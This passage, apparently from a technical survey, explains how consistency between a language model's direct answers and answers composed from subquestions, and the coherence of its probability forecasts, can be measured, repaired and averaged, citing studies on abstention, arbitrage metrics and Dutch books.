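The usual way to estimate a model's confidence is to ask the same question several times, with some randomness in the replies, and see how often the answers match. This detects hesitation, but a model that is confidently wrong will give the same wrong answer every time. *Operadic consistency* compares this method with checking whether a model's direct answer matches the one composed from parts. On HotpotQA and DROP, agreement among ten samples per question, each including written reasoning, correlated with accuracy across the twelve models (0.93 and 0.87) about as strongly as agreement between the direct and composed answers did. On MuSiQue and StrategyQA, the correlation for repeated sampling was only 0.43 and 0.46.

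An evaluator usually wants to know which individual answers to trust, and the results on that question are more mixed. The table shows how well each method alone predicts whether a direct answer is correct, measured by pseudo-R², which is 0 for a useless predictor and higher for a better one.

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct against composed answer | 0.179 | 0.199 | 0.180 | 0.089 |
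| Ten samples with reasoning | 0.143 | 0.099 | 0.088 | 0.084 |
| Ten short samples without reasoning | 0.141 | 0.093 | 0.183 | 0.152 |

The second row seems to put repeated sampling at a disadvantage. The model gave the short answer under test without reasoning, but the ten samples show how stable its answers are when it does reason. Ten short samples are a closer match. They do slightly better than the composed answer on StrategyQA and much better on DROP, but much worse on MuSiQue. They also take ten calls to the model instead of three.

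For their main practical result, Bottman, Liu and Richardson scored each answer using both its agreement with the composed answer and the agreement among three reasoning samples. They then calculated the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which is 50% for a random score. Adding the composed answer raised this chance by 9 to 16 percentage points over the three samples alone.

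They describe this as an equal-compute comparison because each method takes three calls. But the combined score uses both methods, so it takes six calls, while the samples alone take three. The additional calls take little compute for these models, since each reply was limited to 64 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 512 for a reasoning sample. Adding the composed answer to ten samples also produced a gain, though a smaller one. So the composed answer seems to contain information that repeated sampling misses, but the size of the gain at truly equal compute is unknown.

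### Models that reason before answering

The same researchers tested five models that write out long reasoning before they answer, including DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi-K2.6. They used 100 questions from each of four sets, replacing HotpotQA with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Another model extracted a two-step split from each piece of reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, Paul has $15 and buys bread for $2, butter for $3 and juice for twice the price of the bread. The extracted subquestions were how much he spent ($9) and how much he had left ($6). The second answer matched the direct answer.

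The researchers discarded cases where the reasoning contained no clear subquestion, usually 5–15% of the total. For the rest, they took the first subanswer from the reasoning and asked the model only the second subquestion afresh. A mistake in the first step therefore carries over into the composed answer, and if the direct answer rests on the same mistake, the check will pass.

For these models, three repeated samples predicted correctness better than the composed answer did (a pseudo-R² of 0.174 against 0.128). Using both raised the pseudo-R² to 0.226 and increased the chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one by 5 to 13 percentage points over three samples alone. But the extra calls here all involve long reasoning, so the combined method uses about twice as much computation. Compared with ten samples, the improvement was only 1 to 5 points, and on StrategyQA and DROP it was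 indistinguishable from zero.

One failure the check caught was on the question of whom the female star of *Gone with the Wind* was married to. The model's direct answer was Clark Gable, her co-star. Its reasoning had correctly identified her as Vivien Leigh, and when the researchers asked whom Leigh was married to, the model named both of her husbands. The reference answer was the second, Laurence Olivier. A strong association had apparently led the model to the wrong man in its direct answer, and asking again in the same way may not reveal this sort of error.

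The results may not carry over to the strongest systems. The twelve ordinary models didn't include the largest commercial ones, such as GPT-5, and the five reasoning models tested are too few for firm conclusions. The researchers also didn't test splits with more than two steps.

### Declining to answer

Madhwal and colleagues tested larger commercial models and longer splits. They put 1,433 questions from six sets to nine models, which had to answer from memory, and they asked each question in three ways:

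- Direct: the model answers the whole question at once.
- Assistive: the model receives all the subquestions together and answers them in a single reply.
- Incremental: the model answers each subquestion separately, without seeing the original question or the other steps, as in factored decomposition.

The second and third methods use the same split, so the study compares the direct answer with two ways of carrying out one split. On MuSiQue, the hardest set, GPT-5.1, a 2025 model, was the most consistent of the nine models. Its direct answer matched the incremental one 59.7% of the time and the assistive one 64.9% of the time. On Mintaka, which has easier questions, the figures were above 92%. For Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, the match rate on MuSiQue was only about 12% with either method.

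For weaker models, splitting the question often produced a better answer. Llama 3.3 70B answered 45.5% of the Bamboogle questions correctly when asked directly and 72.4% with the assistive method. The strongest models gained little or lost accuracy. GPT-5.1's accuracy on MuSiQue fell from 53.9% to 46.1% with the incremental method, so an evaluator can't simply replace the model's direct answers with answers built from parts.

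The researchers instead used the composed answer to decide when to withhold the direct one and reply "I don't know", a rule they call disagreement-based abstention. The table gives the rule's precision and then its recall for the assistive method. Precision is the share of withheld answers that were wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the rule withheld.

| Model | Bamboogle | FRAMES | Mintaka | MuSiQue |
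|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 86%, 63% | 66%, 52% | 68%, 32% | 75%, 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57%, 44% | 69%, 52% | 52%, 30% | 83%, 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93%, 84% | 95%, 92% | 91%, 76% | 96%, 93% |

The rule appears to work best for the small model mostly because that model is nearly always wrong. On MuSiQue, only 9% of its direct answers were correct, so withholding every answer would give 91% precision and 100% recall, hardly worse than the rule's 96% and 93%. The figures for GPT-5.1 are more informative. On Mintaka, about two thirds of the answers the rule withheld were wrong, but it let through two thirds of the model's errors.

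Madhwal and colleagues found that their disagreement rule usually did better than asking the model "Are you sure?", but not on CRAG, a question set on which GPT-5.1 often gave the same wrong answer by both routes. On CRAG, the rule had a 67% chance of ranking a correct answer above a wrong one, compared with 74% for the follow-up question. Withholding an answer if either test failed raised that chance to 81%, so the two tests must catch partly different errors.

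The disagreement rule's advantage over repeated sampling depends on how many samples must agree. At first, the researchers withheld an answer only if fewer than four of seven samples agreed. On MuSiQue, this caught just 5% of GPT-5.1's errors. They then chose the best threshold for each model, which was usually six or seven matching samples. Repeated sampling improved a great deal, and for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models in this comparison, it did better than the disagreement rule (76% against 73% on the same ranking measure). The disagreement rule stayed ahead for the other three. The assistive method used 5.6 times as many tokens as a single direct answer, and repeated sampling used 6.5 times as many, while "Are you sure?" used only 1.3 times as many.

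When the two answers conflict, usually both are wrong. This was true of about two thirds of the conflicts that the researchers classified for each of two models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the rest, the direct answer was the correct one almost exactly as often as the composed answer. For example, when asked directly, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named the Wilshire Grand Center as the tallest building in the state that contains Yosemite National Park. When the question was split into parts, it identified the state as California but then named the Salesforce Tower. Madhwal and colleagues suggest that correct direct answers of this kind may come from shortcuts, with the model unable to produce the intermediate facts.

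### Wrong answers that agree

Errors on which both routes agree matter most to an evaluator who relies on the check. *Operadic consistency* doesn't report how common they are, but it gives an example. When asked which place gets the most rain in the state where Sandy High School is, the model answered "coastal mountains" both directly and through the split, while the reference answer was "the Coast Range". This is a mild case, since the model was arguably right but too vague. The researchers take it as a reason to use the check alongside other signals and not as a training target by itself.

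The figures published by Madhwal and colleagues make it possible to calculate the rate for their models. On MuSiQue, 53.9% of GPT-5.1's direct answers were correct. Correct answers were 5.3 times as common among the questions where the direct and assistive answers agreed as among those where they conflicted. That means that 45.3% of all questions had a correct direct answer that also passed the check:

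53.9% × 5.3 / 6.3 ≈ 45.3%

Of all questions, 64.9% passed the check and 19.6% passed it with a wrong answer, so about 30% of the agreeing answers were wrong. The same calculation gives the following results for GPT-5.1 on all six sets.

| Question set | Direct answers that were wrong | Questions where the answers agreed | Agreeing answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bamboogle | 15% | 89% | 9% |
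| Mintaka | 14% | 94% | 10% |
| HotpotQA | 26% | 79% | 15% |
| FRAMES | 28% | 79% | 17% |
| CRAG | 35% | 82% | 26% |
| MuSiQue | 46% | 65% | 30% |

These are estimates from rounded figures, and for Bamboogle, which has only 123 questions, the precision and recall given earlier imply about 6% instead of 9%. Even so, an answer that passes the check is more likely to be correct than an unchecked one, though the improvement is modest on the harder sets. On CRAG, about a quarter of agreeing answers were wrong, compared with a third of all answers. For Llama 3.3 70B on MuSiQue, about 41% of agreeing answers were wrong.

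Agreement is thus weakest as evidence on the question sets where the model makes the most mistakes, which are probably the most similar to questions that nobody can grade. A model that lacks a fact, or has learned a false one, can make the same error whether it answers directly or step by step. On yes-or-no questions, such as those in StrategyQA, two wrong answers always match.

### More than one split

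Both of these experiments compare a direct answer with the answer from one split. The general definition by Bottman and Richardson is more demanding, since it requires agreement between all the partial versions of a split. The First Lady chain has two joins, one between the date and the President and one between the President and his wife. An evaluator can merge the questions on either side of a join or ask them separately, which gives four versions:

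- "Who was First Lady when World War 2 ended?"
- "Who was President when World War 2 ended?", then "Who was …'s wife?"
- "When did World War 2 end?", then "Who was First Lady at …?"
- All three subquestions separately.

Each additional join doubles the number of versions, so a split into six subquestions has 32. The extra versions could help locate an error, which a single comparison can't do. Suppose the first two versions lead to Eleanor Roosevelt and the last two to Bess Truman. Only the first two require the model to connect the end of the war with the President in a single step, so that connection is the likely source of the mistake.

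The four versions still rely on mostly the same facts. If the model believes that Franklin Roosevelt was President until 1946, it can answer "Eleanor Roosevelt" in all four. The two splits in the rail line example concern different events, the council vote and the tunnel, so a mistaken belief about the council needn't affect both. Comparing splits like these would be a stronger test, provided the model's errors on them aren't correlated for some other reason.

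## Measuring and repairing probabilities that do not fit together

Two probabilities, unlike two names, can disagree by a little or a lot. In the rail line example, the direct forecast was 0.30, the split on the council vote gave 0.40, and the split on the tunnel gave 0.26. An evaluator has to decide which of these gaps are large enough to matter, and people who rely on the forecasts may want to repair the forecasts. One method does both, and its repair comes with a mathematical guarantee that is easy to misread.

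### Any event can supply a split

The rule behind 0.40 and 0.26 is the law of total probability. It holds for any event Q, so an evaluator can test a forecast by splitting it on any other event. Splitting on an unrelated event, such as a coin toss, tests very little, because a sensible model gives the same probability to P, to P given heads and to P given tails. An event that bears on P is a better test, because the model has to work out how much that event changes the probability of P.

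The composed answer is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it always lies between them, which sometimes helps to locate an error. The model put the chance of opening at 0.6 with the money and 0.2 without it. The direct forecast of 0.30 lies between these figures, so a wrong Pr(Q) could explain the whole mismatch. If the direct forecast had been 0.15, no value of Pr(Q) would have made the forecasts consistent, and at least one of the other three probabilities would have to be wrong.

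### The profit a bettor can guarantee

The difference between two probabilities is a poor measure of how badly they conflict. Forecasts of 0.50 and 0.60 are fairly similar, but 0.01 describes an event that happens one time in a hundred, and 0.11 one that happens about one time in nine. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir et al., ICLR 2025) measures the conflict by how much a bettor could win from it.

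Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.6 that the rail line will open and 0.6 that it won't. The researchers treat these forecasts as prices in a betting market. A bookmaker with fixed prices would lose without limit, so they imagine a market maker whose prices move as people trade. A trader who moves the price of an event from p₀ to p₁ earns log(p₁/p₀) if the event happens and log((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀)) if it doesn't, where log is the natural logarithm.

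A bettor who sees the two prices of 0.6 can move both to 0.5. Exactly one of the two events will happen, and the total profit is the same whichever it is:

log(0.5/0.6) + log(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.182 + 0.223 = 0.041

The arbitrage metric is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee in this way, whatever happens. For an event x and its opposite, with forecasts F(x) and F(not x), it has an exact formula:

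V = −2 log( √(F(x) × (1 − F(not x))) + √((1 − F(x)) × F(not x)) )

If both forecasts are 0.6, each square root is √0.24, or about 0.490. Their sum is 0.980, its logarithm is −0.0204, and V is again about 0.041. If the two forecasts add up to 1, the square roots do too, and the profit is zero.

Paleka and colleagues count a set of answers as a violation if a bettor could make a guaranteed profit of at least 0.01 from it. Forecasts of 0.5 for an event and 0.6 for its opposite allow a profit of 0.01. Their sum is off from 1 by 0.1, as is the sum of 0.89 and 0.01, but the second pair allows a profit of about 0.057 because the metric is more sensitive near 0 and 1.

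The same method works for the rail line if bets on a conditional forecast count only when the condition comes true. The direct forecast and the split on the council vote allow a guaranteed profit of about 0.011 and narrowly fail the check, while the direct forecast and the split on the tunnel allow only about 0.002 and pass. Passing here means that the disagreement is small enough to tolerate, since 0.30 and 0.26 can't both be right.

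The researchers' second measure, which they call the frequentist metric, is based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the world 400 times and counts how often each event occurs. This forecaster's probabilities would be slightly inconsistent by chance, so the metric measures how far a mismatch exceeds what chance would produce.

### Ten checks and forecasting accuracy

Paleka and colleagues took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used language models to write 1,000 more from news articles. All the questions were about events in mid-2024 whose outcomes were known by the time of the study but came after the models' training data. GPT-4o then combined the questions into sets, such as P, Q and "P and Q". One model call discarded sets that lacked the intended logical relation. Another rated how relevant the questions were to each other, which avoided unrelated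 combinations such as a company's share price given a country's rice harvest.

The forecasters were eight models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini, o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three sizes of Llama 3.1. Most were tested both with and without written reasoning, and most answered 500 sets of questions for each check. Violations were common even for o1-mini, a reasoning model. On questions from the forecasting sites, it failed the negation check 58% of the time and the total probability check 47%.

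Because the outcomes were known, the researchers could compare consistency with accuracy. They measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The table shows the correlation across forecasters between the guaranteed profit on each check and the Brier score. A positive number means more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate.

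| Check | What the forecasts must satisfy | Forecasting sites | News questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P and its opposite add up to 1 | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If P implies Q, P is no more likely than Q | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And | "P and Q" is no more likely than P or Q alone, and at least Pr(P) + Pr(Q) − 1 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
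| Or | "P or Q" is at least as likely as either event and no more likely than their sum | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| And-or | Pr(P) + Pr(Q) = Pr(P or Q) + Pr(P and Q) | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| But | Pr(P or Q) = Pr(P) + Pr(Q and not P) | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | Pr(P and Q) = Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | Pr(P and Q and R) = Pr(P) × Pr(Q given P) × Pr(R given P and Q) | 0.78 | 0.75 |
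| Total probability | Pr(P) equals the figure composed from a split on Q | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy best on both sets of questions. They compare a direct answer with one built from a chain of steps, much like the First Lady example. The total probability check also compares a direct answer with a composed one, but it was almost no use for predicting accuracy. This result depends partly on the metric. With the frequentist metric, the check's correlation with accuracy was 0.77 instead of 0.20 on questions from the forecasting sites, but still only 0.06 on news questions.

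The difference may arise because some checks are easy to pass without knowing anything. The researchers point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and total probability checks. The same forecaster fails the conditional check, because 0.5 × 0.5 isn't 0.5. It is one of only three checks out of ten that this forecaster fails, along with the "but" and double conditional checks, and these three have the highest correlations on the news questions. This explanation is only partial, because the pattern is less clear on the other set, where the "but" check did poorly.

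Paleka and colleagues warn that their selection of forecasters was small and that part of the correlation arises because better models are better at both tasks. The models' error rates on MMLU, a general knowledge exam unrelated to forecasting, correlated with their Brier scores at 0.55 on the forecasting sites and 0.38 on the news questions. All ten checks together did only a little better, at 0.62 and 0.49. The conditional checks had a larger advantage over the exam, but picking the best of ten checks after seeing the results is likely to overstate how well it works. As with the factual questions, a correlation across models doesn't show which individual answers to trust.

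### Replacing the forecasts with consistent ones

To win the guaranteed profit, the bettor has to move the prices to new values, and these new values always fit together. Paleka and colleagues therefore use them as repaired forecasts. Their system, ArbitrageForecaster, handles a question as follows:

1. It generates related questions, such as the opposite of the original or the parts of a split.
2. It asks the underlying model for a forecast on each question.
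3. It calculates the prices that would earn the bettor the largest guaranteed profit.
4. It returns the new price for the original question.

For two wordings of the same question, the repair averages the log odds of the two forecasts, log(p/(1 − p)), and converts the result back to a probability. Forecasts of 0.7 and 0.4 both become about 0.555. The table shows the same calculation for the rail line and the split on the council vote.

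| | Original forecast | Repaired forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pr(P) | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Pr(Q) | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Pr(P given Q) | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Pr(P given not Q) | 0.20 | 0.17 |

The repair changes all four numbers because the inconsistency doesn't show which one was wrong. If the only mistake was in Pr(Q), which should have been 0.25, the repair barely corrects it and moves the three correct forecasts, including the one for P, away from their correct values.

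Repaired forecasts can still fail the check used to repair them. Suppose the model gives 0.5 to a question, 0.6 to a rewording of it, and 0.7 to a rewording of the rewording. ArbitrageForecaster pairs each question with its own rewording, so the first forecast becomes about 0.55 and the second about 0.65, and the two still disagree. Applying the procedure again to the repaired forecasts brings them closer, but the cost grows quickly. One round with all ten checks takes 49 model calls per question. With GPT-4o-mini, a cheap model, the researchers estimate that each question costs about $0.02 for one round and about $2,500 for four.

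They therefore tested only four versions, all with GPT-4o-mini. Three repeated the repair on negation, on paraphrase, or on both. The fourth applied total probability several times in a row, with a new event Q each time. The table shows results on the news questions after four rounds. All rows except the last give the average guaranteed profit. Lower numbers are better in every row.

| | No repair | Negation | Paraphrase | Negation and paraphrase | Total probability |
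|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation check | 0.036 | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.025 |
| Paraphrase check | 0.013 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| Total probability check | 0.015 | 0.007 | 0.012 | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| "And" check | 0.006 | 0.035 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Conditional check | 0.062 | 0.131 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 0.040 |
| All ten checks | 0.030 | 0.046 | 0.026 | 0.031 | 0.017 |
| Brier score | 0.185 | 0.201 | 0.175 | 0.202 | 0.173 |

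Every repair improved results on the check it targeted, but not reliably on the others. Repairing on negation cut negation violations by almost 90%, but it more than doubled violations on the conditional check and made the forecasts less accurate. An evaluator who looked only at the negation check would have concluded that the model had improved a lot.

The last column looks better. Repairing on total probability reduced the average profit on all ten checks and slightly improved accuracy. The researchers had expected this version to help in general, but they don't regard the result as clear evidence, and they found no reliable gain in accuracy overall. Each round also adds a new split, so the final forecast combines several separate estimates, which often improves a forecast even when nobody is trying to make it coherent. The researchers suggest comparing this version with a model that simply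 thinks about the same related questions before answering.

Some evidence suggests that training a model to forecast accurately improves its consistency more than making its forecasts consistent improves their accuracy. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, cites an experiment by Chandak and colleagues (2025), who trained a model on the outcomes of forecasting questions. The model's violations on these ten checks decreased, although the training didn't target consistency.

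### A guarantee about the total

Repairing the incoherent forecasts made the Brier score worse in two of the four experiments. This seems to contradict a theorem. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, proved that for any incoherent set of forecasts there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, which seems to imply that repair must improve accuracy.

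The theorem applies to proper scoring rules, which give forecasters the best expected score only if they state what they believe. One example is the Brier score, which penalizes the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Someone who believes that an event has a 60% chance expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying 0.6 and 0.2425 for saying 0.65. If the penalty were the absolute difference instead, the expected penalty would fall from 0.48 to 0.47, so the forecaster would do better by exaggerating.

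Predd and colleagues add up the penalties for all the events in a set and prove two results about the total:

- If the forecasts are incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible outcome.
- If the forecasts are coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible outcome.

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. The model's forecasts of 0.6 for the line's opening and 0.6 for its not opening form the point (0.6, 0.6). The two possible outcomes are the points (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the total penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome that occurs. All coherent forecasts lie on the line segment between the two outcomes. The nearest of them, (0.5, 0.5), is closer to both outcomes than the original forecast is, so its penalty is lower whichever occurs. The same argument works for other proper scoring rules, using a generalised kind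 of distance.

The next table separates the total penalty into its two parts.

| Question | Line opens: before repair | Line opens: after repair | Line doesn't open: before repair | Line doesn't open: after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Will it open? | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
| Will it fail to open? | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The total falls from 0.52 to 0.50 in both cases, as the theorem requires. But if the line opens, the penalty for "Will it open?" rises from 0.16 to 0.25, while the penalty for the other question falls by more. ArbitrageForecaster returns only the forecast for the original question, and the reported Brier score measures only that forecast. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this score will improve, so there is no contradiction.

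The arbitrage metric also gives a guarantee of this kind. The bettor's profit is the amount by which the new forecasts beat the old ones in total logarithmic score, which is another proper scoring rule. In the rail line example, the repaired forecasts score about 0.011 higher in total, whether or not the council approves the money and whether or not the line opens. But the change to the forecast for P, from 0.30 to 0.35, makes that forecast better if the evidence supports 0.40 and worse if it supports 0.30 or 0.26.

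Forcing the answers to agree doesn't by itself guarantee a better total score. If a model gives 0.7 and 0.4 to two wordings of a question, only a shared figure between about 0.529 and 0.576 scores better in total than the original pair whether or not the event happens. Setting both to 0.4 would also remove the violation, but it would make the total score worse if the event happened. The theorem also gives no basis for choosing between two coherent sets of forecasts.

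A later paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021), shows that similar results hold for scoring rules that aren't sums of separate scores for each event. This strengthens the case for coherence as a standard for a whole set of forecasts, but it doesn't extend the guarantee to a single question.

### How incoherent recent models are

The ten checks each test one rule on a few questions. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tests everything the rules of probability imply for a larger set of questions at once. A Dutch book is a combination of bets that makes a profit whatever happens. Bruno de Finetti proved that one exists exactly when the probabilities are incoherent. A computer can find the most profitable one with linear programming, a standard method for finding the best solution under a set of constraints.

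Andrews and Sarkar keep the prices fixed and limit the bettor's total stake to one unit, so their scores aren't comparable with those from the arbitrage metric above. Forecasts of 0.6 and 0.6 for an event and its opposite score 0.041 on the arbitrage metric and 0.1 on theirs. Their score of 0.1 means that changing each probability by at most ten percentage points can make the whole set coherent, and that no smaller limit would be enough.

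The researchers gave a model a company's last 60 daily share returns, without its name, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Four ranges and their combinations make 14 events, and the researchers asked about each event in a separate session. They repeated this for 100 combinations of a company and a date in late 2025. In one case, a model gave two neighbouring ranges probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the two together 0.8167. A bettor who spread one unit across bets at these three prices could guarantee a profit of about 0.011 units.

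The fifteen models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from August 2025, was the most coherent, with an average profit of 0.002. That is too large to come from rounding, but it hardly matters for most decisions. Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with an average profit of 0.199, so making its forecasts coherent would mean changing some probabilities by about 20 percentage points.

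The models differed much less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, though the two rankings were similar (rank correlation 0.91). This relationship is stronger than in most of the ten earlier checks, but it comes from one narrow type of question. Some of the models were also trained on data from after the test dates. A model that had memorized how the share prices moved would be both accurate and coherent, which could make accuracy and coherence look more closely related than they are.

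Andrews and Sarkar ran their remaining experiments on GPT-OSS-120B. In one of them, more complete splits exposed more incoherence, even with the same number of questions. They compared two sets of eight questions about two companies' shares. Both sets contained the four ranges for company A and four joint events, such as "A falls in this range and B falls in that one". In the linked set, the joint events completely split one of A's ranges according to what B did. In the other set, they were spread over different ranges, so none was completely split. The linked set allowed an average profit about 0.001 higher, and about 0.002 higher when the joint events concerned two days instead of two companies. These differences are small in absolute terms but comparable to the model's average profit of 0.002 in the main test.

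### Irrelevant details and the form of the question

The same model became much less coherent when the researchers added a short note from the person requesting the forecast. Most of the seven notes they tried raised incoherence significantly, some about tenfold. The largest increases came from a note that said "I'm feeling really optimistic about this" and one in which the user claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling of around 70%. Even mentions of the user's morning coffee or a phone battery at 70% had an effect.

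A coherent forecaster could reasonably respond to some of these notes, since an optimistic user might know something. But if it raised the probability of an event, it would have to lower the probability of the opposite by the same amount. The 70% notes probably pull every answer towards the same number, so an event and its opposite both move towards 0.7 and their total rises above 1. By combining several answers, an evaluator can detect an effect of framing that is hard to notice in any single one.

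Telling the model how often past returns had fallen in each range made its answers more coherent, but giving it a procedure for using those frequencies, or a current news headline about the company, made them less coherent. Averaging five answers to each question helped only modestly, because 95% of the answers were identical across all five attempts.

Incoherence almost disappeared when Andrews and Sarkar asked about all 14 events in one prompt. The model can evidently make its probabilities fit together when it gives them all in one response. But this removes most of the check's value for an evaluator, because the model can adjust its last few numbers until they add up. The same problem arises when a prompt includes all the steps of a split.

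The measured incoherence also depends on how researchers get a probability from the model. In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) gave two systems short texts and asked about three labels, of which exactly one applied, such as whether a statement followed from the text, contradicted it or did neither. They asked separately whether each label applied and whether it didn't. One system was Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text. The other was Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary language model. They asked Qwen to write down a probability, and also calculated one from how likely it was to begin its reply with "yes" or "no".

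| System and method | Average distance of the two probabilities from a total of 1 | "Yes" to both questions | "No" to both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.064 | 31 of 480 pairs | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written probability | 0.122 | 47 | 10 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, first word of the reply | 0.293 | 4 | 196 |

Qwen often rejects both a statement and its opposite when judged by the first word of its answer, but tends to accept both when judged by the probabilities it writes. If an evaluator uses a different method for each of two models, any difference between the results may therefore come from the methods. Jev's violations were smaller than Qwen's, but still about five times what random variation between repeated requests would produce.

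Jev did much worse when the split had three parts. Its separate probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average, and to more than 1 for 159 of the 160 texts. Li and colleagues traced this to a small bias in each answer. Jev's average probability for a label was 0.38, when it should have been one third. The sum for a statement and its opposite includes this excess only once, while the sum for three labels includes it three times. A bias too small to notice in a single answer can therefore become substantial in a split with many branches.

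Jev can also answer a single multiple-choice question about all three labels, a format that forces its probabilities to add up to 1. These probabilities still differed from the ones it gave in yes-or-no questions about the same labels by 0.09 on average. A test that used only the multiple-choice format would have missed this disagreement.

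## Averaging or voting over several splits

The three routes to the rail line forecast gave 0.30, 0.40 and 0.26, and someone who needs a single number can average them. This ensembling over decompositions is simpler than repair by arbitrage, because it uses only the final answer from each route. If the answers are names, the evaluator takes a vote instead.

### What an average of 0.32 assumes

An evaluator who reports the plain average, 0.32, assumes that the three routes are equally trustworthy and that their errors aren't all in the same direction. The theorem that revealed the disagreement doesn't justify either assumption. Averaging also doesn't remove the disagreement, since the model's subanswers still imply 0.40 by one split and 0.26 by the other.

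Averaging does have one mathematical guarantee. The squared error of the average equals the mean squared error of the separate answers minus their variance, which measures how widely they spread. If the evidence supports 0.40, the three squared errors are 0.0100, 0 and 0.0196, with a mean of 0.0099. The variance of the three answers is 0.0035, so the squared error of the average is 0.0064.

The average therefore does better than a route picked at random, whatever the correct figure is. It can still do worse than the best route. In this example, the split on the council vote gave exactly the right figure. The gain comes entirely from the disagreement between routes, so averaging would have gained nothing if all three had given 0.26.

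### Different splits or repeated attempts

Most researchers who combine a model's answers repeat one prompt instead of changing the split. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed the standard method, in which the model reasons through the problem several times with some randomness and researchers keep only the most common final answer. Others have since used that answer as a training reward. The model chooses how to break up the problem each time, so its splits may not differ, whereas ensembling over decompositions uses splits that are deliberately different.

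The two methods overlap, because a model may choose a different split on each attempt. *GlobalRAG* (2025) describes a question-answering system that plans its own subquestions. The researchers took five responses to each question and found that over 56% of the correct ones followed distinct plans. This probably overstates the variety, since a plan automatically counts as distinct when its question has only one correct response.

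On hard questions, models often make confident errors that repeated attempts can't remove. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers from three models in the GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three people on a university course had collected the answers with their own prompts, asking each question 50 times. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions with four options. In 77% of GPT-4.1's sets of 50 answers, at least 40 answers were the same, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those sets. GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller model, reached that level of agreement in 62% of its sets, and the majority answer was wrong in 36% of those.

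A different split might avoid such an error, as when a separate question about Vivien Leigh's husband removed the association with Clark Gable. But this works only if the new split doesn't lead to the same error in another way.

### How shared errors limit the average

Suppose an evaluator averages n answers. Each has a random error that is zero on average and has variance s², and the errors of any two answers have correlation r. When the evaluator adds up the answers, the individual errors contribute ns² to the variance of the sum, and the correlations between them contribute n(n − 1)rs². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

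s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

The table shows the result as a multiple of s², the variance of a single answer.

| Number of answers | r = 0 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.60 |

Averaging ten answers with independent errors reduces the variance to a tenth of s², the variance of a single answer. If the errors have a correlation r of 0.6, averaging reduces the variance only to 0.64s², about as much as averaging 1.6 independent answers would. Going from ten answers to a hundred then barely helps, because the variance can't fall below rs². An evaluator with ten similar splits would gain far more by finding ten that are less alike than by adding more similar ones.

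The formula covers errors that vary from question to question and average out to zero. Averaging doesn't reduce a bias shared by all the splits. If the model always underestimates construction delays, and this makes every forecast of an opening 0.10 too high, the average will be 0.10 too high whether it includes three forecasts or three hundred. Someone with a record of past forecasts and actual opening dates could measure the bias and subtract it, but more splits wouldn't reveal it.

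Splits whose errors are unrelated are hard to find. Even a split on the council vote, which seems to have little to do with the tunnel, requires the model to estimate how fast the tunnel is progressing, because that affects how likely the line is to open if the council approves the money. The direct forecast depends on the same estimate.

### Some splits are noisier than others

A composed answer inherits errors from its subanswers, so it can be more or less reliable than a direct one. In *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition*, Ravinder, Kleinmuntz and Dyer (1988) derived a formula for the random error of a composed probability based on the characteristics of its component judgments. They used the formula to calculate how much a split raises or lowers the error compared with a direct judgment.

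A simple version for the rail line shows why the choice of split matters. Suppose the model's errors are small and independent, and each subanswer has the same variance s² as the direct answer. The variance of the figure composed from a split on Q is then roughly

s² × [Pr(Q)² + Pr(not Q)² + (Pr(P | Q) − Pr(P | not Q))²]

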